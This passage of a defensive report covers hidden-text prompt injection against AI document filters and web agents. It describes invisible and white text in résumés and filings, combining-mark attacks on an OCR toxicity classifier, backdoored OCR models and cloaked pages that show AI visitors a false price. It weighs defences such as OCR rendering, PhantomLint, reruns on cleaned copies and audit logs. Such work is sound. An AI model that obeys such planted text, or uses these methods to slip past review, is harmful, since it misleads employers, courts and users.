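A filter could instead leave the text unchanged and warn about words that mix alphabets, which Unicode's security standard treats as a sign of risk. This works badly for Uzbek, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and in which mixed strings are ordinary, according to *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026). A list of invisible characters can't be final, because some characters are invisible in one program but visible in another. An organisation therefore needs different rules for different languages and should keep the original, uncleaned text.

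### Reading the page as an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads text from a picture. A service can render each page as a picture of what a person would see, run OCR on it, and give the model only the resulting text. Text that doesn't appear in the picture then never reaches the model.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues tested OCR on 500 altered inputs for each of their four manipulations, all aimed at an English-to-French translator. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also misread some unaltered sentences, so the translator's score on clean text fell by 6.2% on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

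A later test in *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) was less encouraging. The researchers added combining marks, which are accents that Unicode attaches to the preceding letter. On screen they look like small specks around the words. A toxicity classifier that read the comments through OCR was right 87.6% of the time on the originals, but only 31.8% of the time after a search program had added up to five marks to each. The researchers also asked 194 people to judge 12 altered sentences, and between 80% and 99.5% judged each one correctly. A moderator who judged such cases afresh would therefore catch most of the classifier's errors. Deleting all combining marks beforehand stops the attack, but some languages need them.

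Liu and Ming consider reading the rendered page the strongest defence for PDFs, provided the service does it for every page. Gemini's web chat relied on unseen text in none of their 25 test documents when these were 1, 40 or 80 pages long, but did so in 21 of the 25 when the altered page came at the end of a 120-page file. Liu and Ming infer that the service switches to text extraction for long files, probably to save money. In their own tests, rendering and OCR took over 20 seconds per PDF. The service did not tell users that the method had changed.

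OCR can also read text that people can't see. *PhantomLint* reports that Tesseract, a common OCR program, recognised letters only one brightness step darker than a white page. Blurring low-contrast areas before OCR reduces the problem.

Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge and another* covers the Connecticut case and also promotes the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel. The company says CoCounsel reads Word and PDF files by OCR, which captures only text "visible to the human eye", so hidden instructions never reach the AI. The design is sensible, but the company gives no test results, and the Tesseract finding means that OCR alone doesn't guarantee that hidden instructions are kept out. A court considering the product could test it on files with text of varying faintness.

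OCR does not defend against an adversarial perturbation in a photograph, because a picture of the page contains the altered pixels too. OCR programs are often neural networks themselves, and *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) reported that small pixel changes could make OCR programs of the time misread words. Pictures still need their own defences, such as adversarial training against perturbations and area scaling against hidden images that appear when a picture is resized.

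An OCR program from an untrustworthy supplier could itself be sabotaged. *Invisible Threats* (Conti, Farronato and colleagues, 2023) describes OCR models trained on sabotaged examples to insert an invisible character into their output when a tiny mark appears beside a letter. The paper reports success rates of about 90%, but that figure averages how often the mark worked with how accurately the program read the visible letters, so the mark itself may have worked only 80% of the time. Cleaning the text again after OCR would remove the inserted characters.

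### Showing the reviewer what the model received

An organisation can also leave the model's input unchanged and show it to the reviewer. For a résumé, the screen could display the extracted text beside the page and highlight words that appear on only one side. A certificate listed in white text would then appear as a highlighted line with no visible match on the page. For a picture, the reviewer needs the reduced copy that the model receives, and for a voice message, the converted recording and the transcript. The screen also needs to show a visible symbol in place of each invisible character, because ordinary display software hides these characters in the extracted text as well as on the page.

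This display raises a reviewer's sensitivity to hidden text above zero, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. Its usefulness depends heavily on how many harmless differences it highlights. The text layer of a scanned page contains recognition errors, and an extractor may put a page's columns in a different order. Reviewers will probably stop reading the highlights if every file has them. The display doesn't help with adversarial perturbations.

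### Comparing the two automatically

*PhantomLint* automates the comparison for PDFs and web pages. It divides a document into small blocks of text and uses a language model to look for wording that resembles ten typical phrases, such as "this candidate is well qualified". For each suspicious block, it finds the area that the block occupies on the page, draws that area as a picture and runs OCR on it. If T is the set of words extracted from the file and O the set that OCR finds in the picture, the hidden words are

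H = T \ O

which means the words in T that are missing from O. The program raises an alarm if the hidden words overlap with the suspicious wording. It compares small areas because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page, as they would be in a paper about prompt injection.

Its developer, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, tested it on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Flagged |
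|---|---|---|
| Made for the test, with hidden commands | 26 | 26 |
| Real documents with hidden commands | 113 | 113 |
| Real documents with visible commands | 6 | 0 |
| Papers accepted at the ICML 2025 conference | 3,257 | 3 |

All three alarms among the conference papers were false, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. OCR had misread unusual letters in two papers and very small print in the third.

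The perfect score on real documents is little evidence that the program can detect commands worded differently, because Murray found most of the documents by searching the web for the kind of phrase that the program looks for. He chose the ICML papers because the organisers had reported hidden commands in some of them, yet the program found none. The authors may have removed the commands before publication, or the program may have missed them.

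*PhantomLint* also checks only text that resembles a command, so it would miss the hidden skills in most of the résumés hireEZ flagged, but one of hireEZ's detectors compares all the text. Fewer than one résumé in 1,000 in hireEZ's data contained hidden commands, so even *PhantomLint*'s low false-alarm rate would matter. If résumés caused false alarms as often as research papers do, then among 100,000 résumés it would find at most about 100 with commands and raise about 90 false alarms. Résumés are shorter, so they may well cause fewer.

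The program took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole conference. Liu and Ming's scanner needs less than 0.3 seconds per PDF because it doesn't draw the page. It checks the file's structure for features that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as invisible lettering or replacement text. In 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, it reported hidden text in 0.48% and replacement text in 0.46%. But 6.8% of academic papers triggered its font warning. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these papers and found nothing wrong. Common typesetting software produces the kind of font that triggers the warning. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files to compare in full, not to reject files.

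Such a scanner has to work on the original file because, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out, extracting the text discards the positions, fonts and drawing instructions that show whether it was visible. They trained a detector on both the file's structure and its text. In all 973 pairs of generated PDFs, each with one manipulated and one harmless version, it rated the manipulated version as more suspicious. A simpler model that used only the text got a perfect score on the main test, but failed checks for whether it was exploiting accidental clues in the test files. They don't claim that their detector would do as well on real documents.

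### Running the decision again

Another check tests whether the hidden content affects the decision. The organisation runs the AI filter on the original file and on a cleaned copy, such as one rebuilt from the rendered page, and sends the case to a person if the answer changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, so they can find errors without knowing the right answer. For example, invisible text in a job application shouldn't affect the result, so an employer can treat a changed answer as a sign of a problem without knowing whether the applicant deserves an interview.

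The closest evidence is Liu and Ming's control runs, where the false answer disappeared every time they removed the manipulation. But they had built the files and knew exactly what to remove. A general cleaning program may leave part of an attack in place.

A rerun doubles the number of model calls, and some answers will change even without manipulation, because OCR makes mistakes and a language model may answer differently when it receives the same file twice. Suppose the answer changes for 2% of honest résumés and 80% of manipulated ones. If ten of 1,000 résumés are manipulated, about 28 answers will change, eight of them for manipulated files. That is 29% of the changed answers, compared with 7.5% of the disagreements between a person and the filter in the earlier example. The real figures could be quite different, but a filter's two answers should normally match each other more often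 than they match a recruiter's. Software can also rerun every case instead of a sample.

When a filter ranks applicants, the organisation should compare their ranks as well as whether they pass. The applicant who rose from 60th place to 12th by listing skills in hidden text would drop back when the filter ranked her cleaned résumé. The drop would expose the manipulation even if she met every requirement of the job.

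Cleaning can also bring unfair suspicion on honest applicants. If it damages Persian words or accented names, the model's answer will change more often for applicants whose résumés contain them, and they will face extra scrutiny more often. The person who handles the case therefore needs to see what the cleaning removed as well as the alert.

The organisation can rerun the model on a slightly rotated or rescaled copy of a photograph. This often restores the correct label, unless the attacker has prepared for that change.

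### Web pages that differ by visitor

All these checks assume that the reviewer and the model start from the same file, which may not be true of a web page. Each request to a web server reveals something about the program that sent it, such as its declared name and network address, so a site can send one page to people and another to AI visitors. This is called cloaking, and site owners used it on search engines long before security researchers began demonstrating it on AI agents in 2025.

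Ordinary hidden text is easier to investigate. In September 2026, Adrian Saxton (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026) published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions to AI assistants. Four of them reached his AI agents as page text, including one telling them to say that the £52 subscription was free. The agents ignored the instructions and gave the right price. Anyone who examined the page's code could have found all six.

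Now suppose the server had sent residents a page that priced the service at £52 and AI visitors a page that said it was free. An auditor who opened the address would see £52 and find nothing suspicious in the page's code. OCR wouldn't protect the agent, because the false price would be visible in the copy it received. That copy would also contain no command for the agent to refuse.

Saxton doesn't rely on his agents' refusals. Once an agent has read a web page, a separate program blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands. This limits what a malicious page can make the agent do, but it would not correct a false price.

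An auditor can look for cloaking by requesting the page both as an AI agent and as an ordinary browser. *PhantomLint* cites a 2017 detector by Ruian Duan and colleagues that compared a crawler's copy of a page with the copy that visitors received. However, legitimate pages also vary with the time, the visitor's location and the advertisements, and a site that cloaks may detect the auditor or have removed the false version before the audit. The auditor therefore needs the copy that the model received, which someone must have stored at the time.

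### What an audit log must keep

The log should keep each file or web page as it arrived, and also the text, resized image or sampled sound that the model received, because an auditor who repeats the conversion from the original may get a different result. In Liu and Ming's tests, GPT-5.4 relied on unseen text in 21 of the 25 documents through OpenAI's interface, but in 17 through Microsoft's Azure. The log should therefore also record the name, version and settings of the conversion software, and for a web page the address, the time and the details of the request. It should keep text with its stored characters and, if a program cleaned the text, include the versions from before and after.

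To reconstruct the decision, an auditor also needs the model's version, its instructions and its full answer, including any score. To judge the human review as well, the auditor needs a record of what the reviewer saw and decided, and whether they already knew the AI's answer. The log has to include rejected applications too, so that someone can later sample them for good applicants the filter turned down.

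Commercial services make this comparison difficult because they don't normally show customers the text they extract. The information they do show can be misleading. In one of Liu and Ming's tests, the assistant Kimi displayed the name of an extraction program, but its answer didn't match that program's output. Customers can avoid the problem by converting files themselves, sending the service only the result and keeping a copy. Otherwise, they can submit test files with known differences and infer from the answers which kind of text reaches the model.

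Employers may also want to delete résumés, because they contain personal data. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can prove that a stored copy is unchanged, but it can't restore a deleted one. An employer that keeps only hashes and scores can't find out whether hidden text affected a decision.
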